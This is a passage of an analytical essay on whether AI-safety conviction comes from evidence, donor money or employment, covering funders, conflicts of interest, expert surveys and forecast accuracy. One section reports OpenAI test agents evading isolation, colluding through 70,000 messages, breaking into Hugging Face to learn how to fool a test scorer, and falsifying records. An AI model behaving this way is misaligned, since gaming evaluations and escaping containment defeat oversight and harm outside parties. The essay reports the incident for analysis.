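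CFAR ran a small randomised trial in 2012 and found that its workshop made participants more emotionally stable and more confident in their ability to solve problems. Keys's later *2015 Longitudinal Study* of 135 participants had no control group, because it is expensive to find people who want to attend a workshop and then keep them away for a year.

Even a clear effect on careers would not prove that the field had grown. If a fellow gets a job because of MATS, but the employer would otherwise have hired somebody equally good, the fellowship has only changed who does the work. Only employers can say whether they would have found such a person. In late 2025 MATS conducted 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders about the skills they needed. It could also ask the hiring managers whom they would have hired instead of its fellows.

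An event called Praxis, which *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* presents as a model, is the clearest attempt at persuasion. Its organisers sought out champion debaters and introduced them to AI safety. Nobody could apply, so the event did not draw people who signed up because they were already worried about AI. Champion debaters should be hard to persuade with a bad argument, though they are also unusually good at defending bad arguments. To test whether the event changes minds, the organisers could list a hundred debaters next time, invite fifty at random, and ask all hundred a year later what they think about AI.

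## Donors: did the money create the conviction, and can its recipients be independent?

Donors pay for most of the community's courses, fellowships and conferences, so attending costs little or nothing. The founders' conviction came before the money, which suggests that the money didn't create it. The extropians argued about Vinge's ideas without being paid, and Yudkowsky was drawing up plans for a superintelligence years before the Singularity Institute went looking for a subsistence salary for him. This doesn't rule out the influence of money on people who arrived later, when there were jobs, or on the organisations that now depend on a few donors' fortunes.

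### Who gave what

Peter Thiel was the first large donor. Campos and Schiff call him MIRI's lead donor, and by MIRI's own count he gave it about $1.6 million. The money did not make MIRI agree with him. MIRI grew more afraid of AI, while Thiel grew more afraid of people who want to stop technology. In 2025 he told an audience that the Antichrist of our time would be someone like Yudkowsky. He has also soured on organised giving. Fortune (2026) reported that he had encouraged around a dozen signers of the Giving Pledge, a promise by billionaires to give away most of their wealth, to withdraw from it.

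Jaan Tallinn read Yudkowsky's essays and sought him out in 2009, so he was convinced before he gave any money. He later promised to give away at least the value of 20,000 ether, a cryptocurrency, each year from 2020 to 2024, calculated at that year's lowest price. By his own accounts, he funded $44 million of grants in 2023 and $51 million in 2024.

Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million in 2015. FLI divided the first $7 million or so, including Open Philanthropy's contribution, among 37 of the nearly 300 research teams that applied. This is good early evidence that money could draw academics into the subject, but they may already have been interested and short of funds.

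Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the Ethereum network, made the largest single gift. In 2021 he gave FLI, then a small charity, a huge quantity of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency whose makers had sent him half the supply without asking. FLI valued the gift at about $665 million. That year he also gave MIRI about $4.4 million in ether, Ethereum's currency.

Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 and planned to give at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By the end of June, the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million. Its staff resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promises. Some recipients had to give money back. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000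 Hours, agreed to return about $27 million. Effective altruists were still reckoning with the collapse in August 2026, according to Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026).

Coefficient Giving is the longest-lasting donor and gives the most. According to Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, it has given $7 billion across all causes so far and is expected to give $2 billion in 2026. Most of the money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Other donors gave more than $200 million through it in 2025.

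| Donor | Period | Amount | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiel | From 2006 | About $1.6 million | Gifts to MIRI only |
| Musk | 2015 | $10 million | One gift to FLI for safety research |
| Open Philanthropy | 2015 to 2023 | More than $270 million | Its grants on AI safety |
| Buterin | 2021 | About $665 million | One gift to FLI, at the tokens' value |
| FTX Future Fund | February to June 2022 | $132 million | All causes, and investments as well as grants |
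| Tallinn | 2023 | $44 million | All causes |
| Tallinn | 2024 | $51 million | All causes |
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | More than $150 million | One of its three AI teams |

Adding these figures together would not give a total for the field, because some rows cover all causes, others cover only AI, and FLI has not spent Buterin's gift in a single year. But they show how few donors are involved. If any one of the larger donors had lost interest or lost their money, hundreds of people would have needed another job.

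### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Holden Karnofsky is the best test case, because he argued against the Singularity Institute in public before he directed large sums to its cause.

One of Karnofsky's main objections in 2012 was that a very powerful AI could work as a tool, like Google Maps, which works out the best route and shows it to you but doesn't drive the car. The AI would calculate a plan, display it, and leave people to accept or reject it. He didn't think the institute had explained why anyone would build something more dangerous. He also guessed that AI researchers ignored the institute because they had a good answer of this kind and saw no point in spelling it out.

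In September 2016 he published an account of why he had changed his mind. He had got to know AI researchers and found that they didn't have the good answer he had imagined. He had also watched how they received Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and heard reports from FLI's conference in Puerto Rico.

This looks a lot like persuasion by argument. He had guessed what experts knew, checked, and found he was wrong. He also stayed critical of MIRI. Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI, in 2016, was only $500,000, and the funder's technical advisers thought little of the research they had reviewed. After an outside researcher praised one of MIRI's later papers, Open Philanthropy gave $3.75 million over three years. Grants in 2019 and 2020 brought the total to more than $14 million.

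But Karnofsky's friends were also moving into AI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario and with Paul Christiano. Both men worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. The Amodeis and five others later founded Anthropic, and Karnofsky went to work there in 2025.

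The friendship alone can't explain the timing. Dario Amodei wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog in 2010 (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*), so Karnofsky already knew him when he wrote his criticism. By 2016, though, Amodei was an AI researcher who could tell Karnofsky over dinner which problems were real, and few sceptics had such access.

Karnofsky's personal ties are easier to see in where the money went than in whether he thought AI mattered. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, where his housemates worked, was sixty times the size of its first grant to MIRI. OpenAI was bigger, had stronger researchers and offered a board seat, so someone with no friends there might have made the same choice. But we can't tell whether they would have, and the same people were advising on the field and working in it.

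From the evidence, I think arguments convinced him of the danger, and friendship helped determine whose judgement he trusted about what to do.

### What happened to belief when money came and went

Cari Tuna says she was convinced more slowly. In an interview for Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, she recalled that her heart was in global health for most of her time in philanthropy, and that she didn't fully feel her colleagues' urgency about AI when they began funding safety work in 2015. She changed her mind as evidence of progress accumulated and because she trusted "the colleagues who were closest to it", not because of any single argument. She was paying those colleagues, so in her case the recipients of the money helped convince the donor.

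Writers and researchers persuaded rich people, who then paid for more writing and research. This is roughly what happened with all the big donors except perhaps Bankman-Fried, who came to AI through effective altruism.

FTX's collapse was a crude test of whether grants sustained the beliefs of the people who received them. If they did, some recipients should have lost interest when the grants stopped. McAleese's counts show that the field kept growing. But OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and other donors rescued some of the stranded projects, so we don't know what the field would have done without either the replacement money or the news of ChatGPT.

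Donors can also change what a field believes without changing anybody's mind. Suppose ten out of a hundred graduate students take the danger of an intelligence explosion seriously, and a donor pays those ten to study it. A decade later, they are the experts, and they tell journalists that the danger is serious. The other ninety still disagree, but journalists don't ask them because they work on something else.

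### Shares in the companies

The newest tie is that donors, and people who plan to become donors, own shares in the companies whose products the recipients study.

Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. He and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling it, according to a *New York Times* report reproduced in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. A hostile X user, kevinnbass (2026), says that it is Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, and that the stake grew from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about sixteen months and now makes up most of the foundation's portfolio.

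The growth is believable because investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at roughly $1 trillion shortly before it went public. Confirming the foundation's name and the share of its portfolio requires a tax filing. Regardless of those details, the transfer means Moskovitz and Tuna can't get richer from the shares, but a conflict of interest remains because their nonprofit can give away more if the price rises.

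Anthropic's own giving could be much larger. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published on 18 October, the company committed 5% of its shares to a new fund, "subject to stockholder approval". Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) compares this announcement with the registration statement that Anthropic filed eight days later. By then the company had contributed 846,840,960 shares, and the filing did not mention a stockholder vote. The fund is a wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic, and the board decides who gets the money until it approves some other arrangement.

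The board may also add as much as 2% each time the share price rises by half. The price must close above the threshold on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, so a brief spike won't count.

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, worked out what the promises were worth four days later, when the shares closed at $87.64:

| Promise | Value at that price | How firm it is | When the money can move |
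|---|---|---|---|
| The fund's 5% | $74 billion | Shares already contributed, but to Anthropic's own subsidiary | No timetable |
| Staff pledges and the company's match | About $70 billion | About half of staff take part, and the company gives up to three shares for each one pledged | For many staff, not until spring 2027 |
| The seven founders' 80% | About $118 billion | "Voluntary, revocable" and not legally binding | Up to a year after the listing |

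The founders' figure scales up the Associated Press's estimate of $112 billion at the offer price of $83. A month earlier, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) had used the last private price. The estimated value rose because investors decided that the company was worth more, not because the founders promised more.

Anthropic's founders may well be sincere. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* recounts that two of them, Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, discussed which charities were most effective during a car journey they shared as doctoral students. Kaplan joked last year about how much "largesse" they had to give away at the time.

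Little of this money has reached anybody yet. The staff match is the most established part, and it cost Anthropic $541 million in 2025. The company has also pledged $50 million for Bay Area nonprofits, but not from the new fund.

The most quoted estimate of future giving comes from Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, who told Smith that new giving could reach about $40 billion a year if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. He based this on an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the listings would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Donors who spent a tenth of that each year would give $37 billion. If they spent 5%, the usual legal minimum for an American private foundation, they would give $18.5 billion. Donor-advised funds, where some employees will put their shares, have no minimum payout. DT Next attributes a higher figure to Ransohoff,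 of up to $100 billion a year.

Most of the money will probably go to other causes. The examples in Anthropic's announcement were large gifts to traditional nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people and help for workers displaced by AI, and the company said its safety research would stay in-house. But even 2.5% of Berger's $40 billion would be $1 billion a year, more than six times what Asya's team gave away in 2025.

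### Redwood and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, helped investigate. METR tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood studies how to keep control of systems that might not be trustworthy. Their investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist.

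The financial links run as follows:

- Coefficient gave Redwood $36 million in November 2025. Berger told Smith that such organisations "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".
- Moskovitz and Tuna supply most of Coefficient's money, and a nonprofit to which they gave their shares has a stake in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival.
- In METR's edition of the report, Wijk and colleagues describe Greenblatt as contracting with METR for the work. Cotra had worked for years at Open Philanthropy.
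- OpenAI paid the investigators nothing, which is METR's standard policy. It did provide the credits for running AI models that they used in the work, worth about $400,000 according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*.

What would a conflict of interest predict? That depends on which interest one has in mind.

| Interest | Likely bias |
|---|---|
| The funders' Anthropic shares | Harsh on OpenAI |
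| Grants for work on AI danger | Alarming about any company |
| Wanting OpenAI to let them in again | Gentle on OpenAI |
| The funders' exposure to AI shares in general | Reassuring about the technology |

Almost any report would fit one of these rows, so a critic has to name the bias before reading the findings.

The findings were alarming. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had discovered a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files within days, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill in which some tasks were impossible by mistake. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the program that scored the test worked, so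 that they could fool it.

Other findings were less alarming than a writer trying to frighten people would have wanted. In the cases the investigators saw, agents that reasoned about falsifying their records aimed to deceive the automated scorer, not people. About 7% of the records contained successful falsifications, all small. The investigators also thanked OpenAI's staff and called the exercise an excellent precedent, which is roughly what the third row predicts.

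OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* confirms that OpenAI's agents were responsible and traces the incident mainly to an unreleased research model. This corroboration of the outside investigation is useful because OpenAI had good reason to dispute an unfair account. The two reports aren't fully independent, though, because OpenAI drew on the outside investigation for its own analysis.

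The terms of access seem a bigger threat to independence here than the grants, because they would have limited even an evaluator with no financial ties. The investigators spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices. Their remit excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's plans for preventing a repeat. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, although Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the places they marked.

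Detecting a bias towards Anthropic would require the same team to investigate an equally serious incident there on the same terms. If the team then used softer language or left out more, the shares would be a plausible explanation.

### The charge of dependence

In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) used the Redwood case to argue that independent scrutiny of the leading companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that the people who check on these companies get more money if the companies' shares do well.

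The post by kevinnbass goes much further, describing a loop in which Anthropic's rising shares pay for evaluators and for journalists who write about AI catastrophe, their warnings make Anthropic look powerful and responsible, and its shares rise again. According to the post, METR can't afford to harm Anthropic and is in effect on its payroll.

METR doesn't take companies' money for its assessments, so "payroll" is the wrong word. It also raised about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which pools gifts from many donors. But refusing company pay doesn't answer the point about shares, which leaves the question of how strong that incentive would be.

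The share price matters much less to an evaluator's independence than whether its funder punishes grantees for critical reports. Suppose half of a foundation's assets are Anthropic shares, and it gives an evaluator $20 million a year. If the evaluator publishes a damning report and the shares fall by 2%, the foundation loses 1% of its assets. If it then cuts all its grants in proportion, the evaluator loses $200,000, which is hardly a reason to suppress a report. If the foundation instead ends the grant because the report offended it, the evaluator loses the full $20 million.

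But if the shares fell by 80%, the same evaluator would lose $8 million a year, and so would others like it. Funders and evaluators therefore share an interest in the AI boom continuing, even if no single report could end it.

Grant-makers usually deal with conflicts of interest by declaring them and keeping the person concerned out of the decision. Open Philanthropy declared Karnofsky's ties in 2017. Such rules work when a staff member owns shares in a company or is married to someone there, but not when the foundation itself owns the shares, because then everyone at the foundation has a conflict. The foundation could sell the shares and put the money into more ordinary investments, or it could make long grants without conditions, so that it couldn't retaliate against recipients for years.

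Anthropic sets a stricter standard for part of its own oversight. Its *Form S-1* (2026) describes the trust that can elect most of the company's directors as a body of "financially disinterested" trustees. A foundation whose endowment depended on Anthropic's share price would not meet that description.

The better reply to the critics is that the money hasn't kept people from speaking out. Moskovitz said on the day of the listing that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing". *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it. MIRI took Open Philanthropy's money and opposes anyone building a superintelligence, including Anthropic. MIRI is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because those grants date from before Anthropic existed.

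In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several areas, and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and Lighthaven, lost one of its largest funders. The reasons had more to do with the reputation and limited attention of the couple behind Good Ventures than with Anthropic. Still, every other grantee could see that a large grant might end for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work.

### Critics who feared for their funding

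People can be deterred from criticising funders' views if they expect to be punished for it, even if funders never punish anyone. In December 2021 Carla Cremer and Luke Kemp, two researchers in the field, published a paper arguing that the study of existential risk lacked a rigorous method. They called writing it the most emotionally draining work they had ever done. They wrote 28 versions and had more than twenty people review the paper, choosing about half of the reviewers because they expected them to be sceptical.

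Some reviewers criticised the arguments and improved the paper. Others, often senior scholars, privately told Cremer and Kemp that criticising central figures could end their chances of funding from donors such as Open Philanthropy. According to Cremer and Kemp, some of these people tried to stop the paper's publication, largely because it might offend funders. Others thanked them in private and said they would not have dared to write it.

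Cremer and Kemp added that they didn't know whether the fears were justified. They reported what people expected funders to do, and gave no example of a funder who had done it. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, replied that he would be excited to fund serious criticism and invited applications. His offer was probably sincere, but it doesn't help much if a young researcher thinks the next grant depends on somebody else. A researcher who keeps quiet also leaves no rejected application as evidence.

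Researchers could look for the effect in grant records. They could take everyone whose grant came up for renewal over several years, have outsiders rate the quality of their work without knowing who funded it, and compare renewal rates for those who had publicly criticised the funder or its favourite ideas with rates for those who hadn't. This would miss people who never spoke up, so the researchers would also need to survey grantees anonymously about what they had left out of their papers and why.

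Cremer and Kemp wanted to break up the big funding bodies and make each organisation less reliant on technology billionaires. Anthropic's listing may partly achieve this. Berger describes the company's new donors as a "bunch of individuals", so a critic rejected by one can try another. But these donors all hold Anthropic stock, and many of them work for the company. A charity that hopes to receive some of their shares has a reason to be polite about Anthropic even before it receives any.

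## Do people believe it because of the evidence or because of where they work?

Employees of AI companies often own shares whose value depends on AI, and they see new models before outsiders do. Either could help explain why they take an intelligence explosion more seriously than academics tend to.

The most detailed evidence comes from interviews that Field and colleagues held in August and September 2025. They invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed to talk for 40 to 60 minutes. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, and nine were academics. The other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

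Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they didn't necessarily all predict an explosion. In 18 interviews people worried that automated research would make AI's other dangers worse, and in 17 that laws and institutions would fall behind. Both worries make sense even if research becomes three times as fast and then levels off. Sixteen interviews included technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, although only two people clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

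### Companies and universities

Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements to existing methods. Academics were more divided, and several expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove.

The two groups also differed in how freely they could discuss the subject. All the company researchers said they regularly discussed AI self-improvement at work and that these conversations were welcome. One was impressed that the company's leaders raised the dangers themselves. Another said that in a university "you can't talk about this" for fear of losing funding. A doctoral student said academics who bring it up risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

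Company researchers mostly attributed their views to what they had seen. One remembered what the models could do two and four years earlier, and how the arguments people made then that progress would stall had all turned out to be false. This is real evidence, and outsiders may get less of it in future. Ten of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models that can do AI research to themselves.

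METR, one of the nonprofits that investigated the Hugging Face breach, has since examined this kind of evidence at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's main finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. This supports the company researchers' view that progress had accelerated.

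According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. People close to the evidence have better reasons for their beliefs, but apparently not enough to settle the matter.

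Company researchers also told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave universities for the companies. If so, the companies would be full of believers even if nobody changed their mind after joining. The four former company researchers had mixed views. They may have felt freer to doubt after leaving, or doubters may be more likely to leave.

Sceptics among the participants said that companies answer to investors, who reward ambitious promises. This explains what chief executives say in public better than it explains these interviews, because participants spoke anonymously and had no investors to impress. An employee could still come to believe an exaggeration after hearing it every day. But even though most investors don't want slower research, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed Pacing the Frontier (2026), a statement asking the American government to help develop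 ways to control the pace of automated AI research.

Where people work can lead them to doubt the idea as well as believe it. AI has a long history of broken promises, and academic reviewers reward people for finding faults. One professor described the attitude as "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". This habit protects universities against fads, but it would also make them slow to accept the idea of an intelligence explosion if the evidence were good.

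People who change jobs could help separate these explanations. Suppose researchers made forecasts just before they moved from a university to an AI company, and again a year later. If their first forecasts already resembled those of their new colleagues, that would suggest selection. If their forecasts changed after the move, either the evidence or the office culture could be responsible. Academics who get early access to a company's models but keep their university jobs would see the evidence without working in the company's culture.

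National culture may matter too. A professor from China said that people there thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies simply wanted to make money from applications. If so, building advanced AI does not by itself make people expect an explosion. But this is one person's impression, from a time when the leading American companies had the strongest models.

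### How far to trust the interviews

Field and colleagues recruited ten of the 25 participants through personal networks, including contacts from MATS, the fellowship that paid for the study. They found another seven by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and eight through conference workshops. They also asked participants to recommend people who disagreed with them, which helped, but the study still came from the community whose beliefs it describes.

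The low acceptance rate could also have skewed the result. Suppose that only 73 of the 182 people invited, or 40%, thought automated research was an urgent risk. If 20 of those 73 accepted, but only 5 of the other 109 did, the study would still have found that 20 of its 25 participants held that view. Worried people would have to be six times as likely to accept, which is a large difference, but people are more willing to spend an hour on a subject they think is important.

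Field alone developed the themes used to sort the interviews, and nobody checked whether a second reader would have sorted them the same way. Field and colleagues had Claude classify each participant's position for the charts, although staff from Claude's maker, Anthropic, were among the participants. The paper's counts don't always agree. According to its summary, 17 of 25 participants expected companies to reserve advanced research models for internal use, but according to its results section, half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected this.

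People on both sides described the divide in much the same way, so their description is more reliable than the counts.

### Larger surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the largest surveys that ask about an intelligence explosion. In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, each participant got one of three related questions on the subject. One question set out an argument much like Good's, in which AI systems do nearly all research and development, and the resulting feedback loop greatly accelerates technological progress in less than five years. Most of those who got this question thought the argument had at least about an even chance of being right.

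This is more support than one might expect from a sceptical profession, but the argument is conditional. In the same survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every human job by 2116. A researcher could therefore accept the argument and still not expect it to apply in their lifetime. The corresponding date in the 2022 survey was 2164, so these opinions were not very stable.

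The newest wave, in December 2024, covered more than 1,000 researchers. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that their median forecast for when AI would solve a major unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to such a problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

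Researchers' attitudes may have changed since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development. But people can want that for many reasons other than expecting an intelligence explosion.

### Does knowing more make people worry more?

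Some participants in these debates think that sceptics haven't read the arguments. Severin Field tested this idea in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a separate survey that asked 111 AI experts how well they knew technical terms and what they believed about AI.

One of the terms was "instrumental convergence", the name for Bostrom's point that machines with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals. 63% of the experts had never heard of it or knew nothing about it beyond the name. Those who knew the term were less likely to think that people overstate the catastrophic risks. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it.

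The 63% figure is less damning than it sounds, because AI is a large field and 41% of the same experts were equally unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning courses. Many also seem to have known the idea but not its name, since 51% agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives towards self-preservation and control. And 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

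The link between knowledge and worry is also weak. The correlation was −0.23, so knowing the term accounted for about 5% of the variation in people's answers about overstated risks. Even a strong link would not show which causes which. Reading about instrumental convergence might make people worry, but worried people are also more likely to read about it. Nor would a strong link show that the worry is justified, since people who know a lot about astrology probably also believe in it more than others do.

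A third possibility is that both come from where people work. About ten of the respondents were AI safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. They could produce much of the link by themselves. Here is an invented example:

| | People | Agree that future AI will be a tool without its own goals |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers, who all know the term | 10 | 2 |
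| Other experts who know it | 13 | 5 |
| Other experts who don't | 88 | 36 |

In this example, 7 of the 23 people who know the term agree with the statement (30%), compared with 36 of the 88 who don't know it (41%). The survey's real figures were 29% and 41%. But outside the ten safety researchers, knowing the term makes almost no difference to whether people agree.

Field's survey also included a small experiment, which is better evidence about causes. It randomly gave each participant one of four texts to read. Three warned about advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the differences between texts were too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text, and a few minutes' reading is a poor substitute for years in a field. Still, the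 result does not support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they were shown the argument.

### Who forecast better?

If people who expect an explosion are responding to evidence, they should predict AI progress better than others do. Todd's article compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened and concludes that almost everybody underestimated progress. Todd had reason to welcome that conclusion, having co-founded 80,000 Hours and argued for years that very powerful AI may come soon. But readers can check the numbers, which include some of Todd's own mistakes.

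| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
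| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public made the least accurate forecasts. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen. The groups closest to the technology therefore made the best forecasts. This is the strongest evidence that company researchers' beliefs are based partly on what they know about the technology.

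This is limited evidence, because most of these questions depend on the same trend. Getting several right therefore shows little more than getting one right. Anyone who always predicts fast progress will also look accurate when progress is fast. And most forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected that AI would not yet have had large effects on economic growth or employment.

A longer record would include failed predictions from the community. In 2004 the Singularity Institute, with a programming team of two, thought its design for a general AI was nearly complete. The frontier companies have needed thousands of people and enormous amounts of computing power. A comparison of forecasts made since 2025 includes nobody from that period.

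Some recent predictions have also missed. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant that by August AI could complete eight-hour software tasks half of the time. He reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) that progress had been only somewhat faster than before. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, could complete tasks of 2 hours and 17 minutes half of the time.

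*AI 2027* also looked too fast at the time. In the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a reader pointed out that the scenario had predicted a score of 85% on a well-known software test by the end of that month, but the best result so far was about 75%. A year later Todd put the real pace at 70–90% of the scenario's, which would make it one of the more accurate forecasts. The intelligence explosion it predicts, however, is not due until 2027.

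It can be hard to tell even whether a forecast has failed. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that by the end of the year AI could complete 24-hour software tasks half of the time. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. But in November METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours. The new figure comes from a harder set of tasks, so the comparison is rough, but the original forecast now looks fairly accurate.

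### What METR's task lengths measure

Many of these forecasts rely on METR's measurements. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then finds the task length at which a model fails half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon had been about an hour in March 2025.

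The trend in time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

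Equal steps on METR's chart are not equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the early rise was therefore easy, which makes the later rise more impressive.

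METR's test tasks may not resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's data with what OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their own companies. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Real tasks are messier than test tasks and aren't selected for having answers a computer can check. Naam acknowledges problems with the comparison. For example, some of the tasks that employees give to AI may be impossible, and Anthropic, which has published less, may be well ahead of OpenAI and Google.

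### Fast progress without an explosion

Someone can correctly predict fast progress and still be wrong about an intelligence explosion. A forecaster who expects steady exponential growth might make the same predictions for 2026 as one who expects a runaway loop, and most of the questions Todd scored don't distinguish between the two views.

A shrinking doubling time is better evidence for a loop, because steady exponential growth would keep it constant. By Greenblatt's figures, time horizons doubled about every 210 days over the long run, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. METR's latest figure is about 110 days. The early stages of an intelligence explosion might look like this, but companies have also been spending far more on chips and researchers, which could shorten the doubling time without any loop.

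METR's study of Anthropic is more relevant because METR tried to estimate AI's own contribution, but a doubling of speed doesn't show what will happen next. If AI made research two, four and then eight times as fast in successive years, the feedback loop would be sustaining itself, whereas figures of 2, 2.5 and 2.7 would mean it was weakening. By Mowshowitz's account, METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That favours the believers, but one measurement can't show which pattern research is following.

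Judgement is the most likely bottleneck. In 15 of the 25 interviews, people distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected AI to have more trouble with the ideas. METR's newer tests give this some support. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

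Suppose that choosing experiments and judging the results takes a quarter of a research team's time, and that AI does everything else instantly. The team would work four times as fast, and no improvement in coding could make it any faster. That would be an extraordinary change for an AI company, but an intelligence explosion would require AI to choose the experiments and judge the results too. METR finds that models are improving at tasks that are hard to score, so the people who expect this may be right. Their good record on mathematics and coding is only weak evidence that they are.

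## Companies and investors: did the warnings speed up what they warned of?

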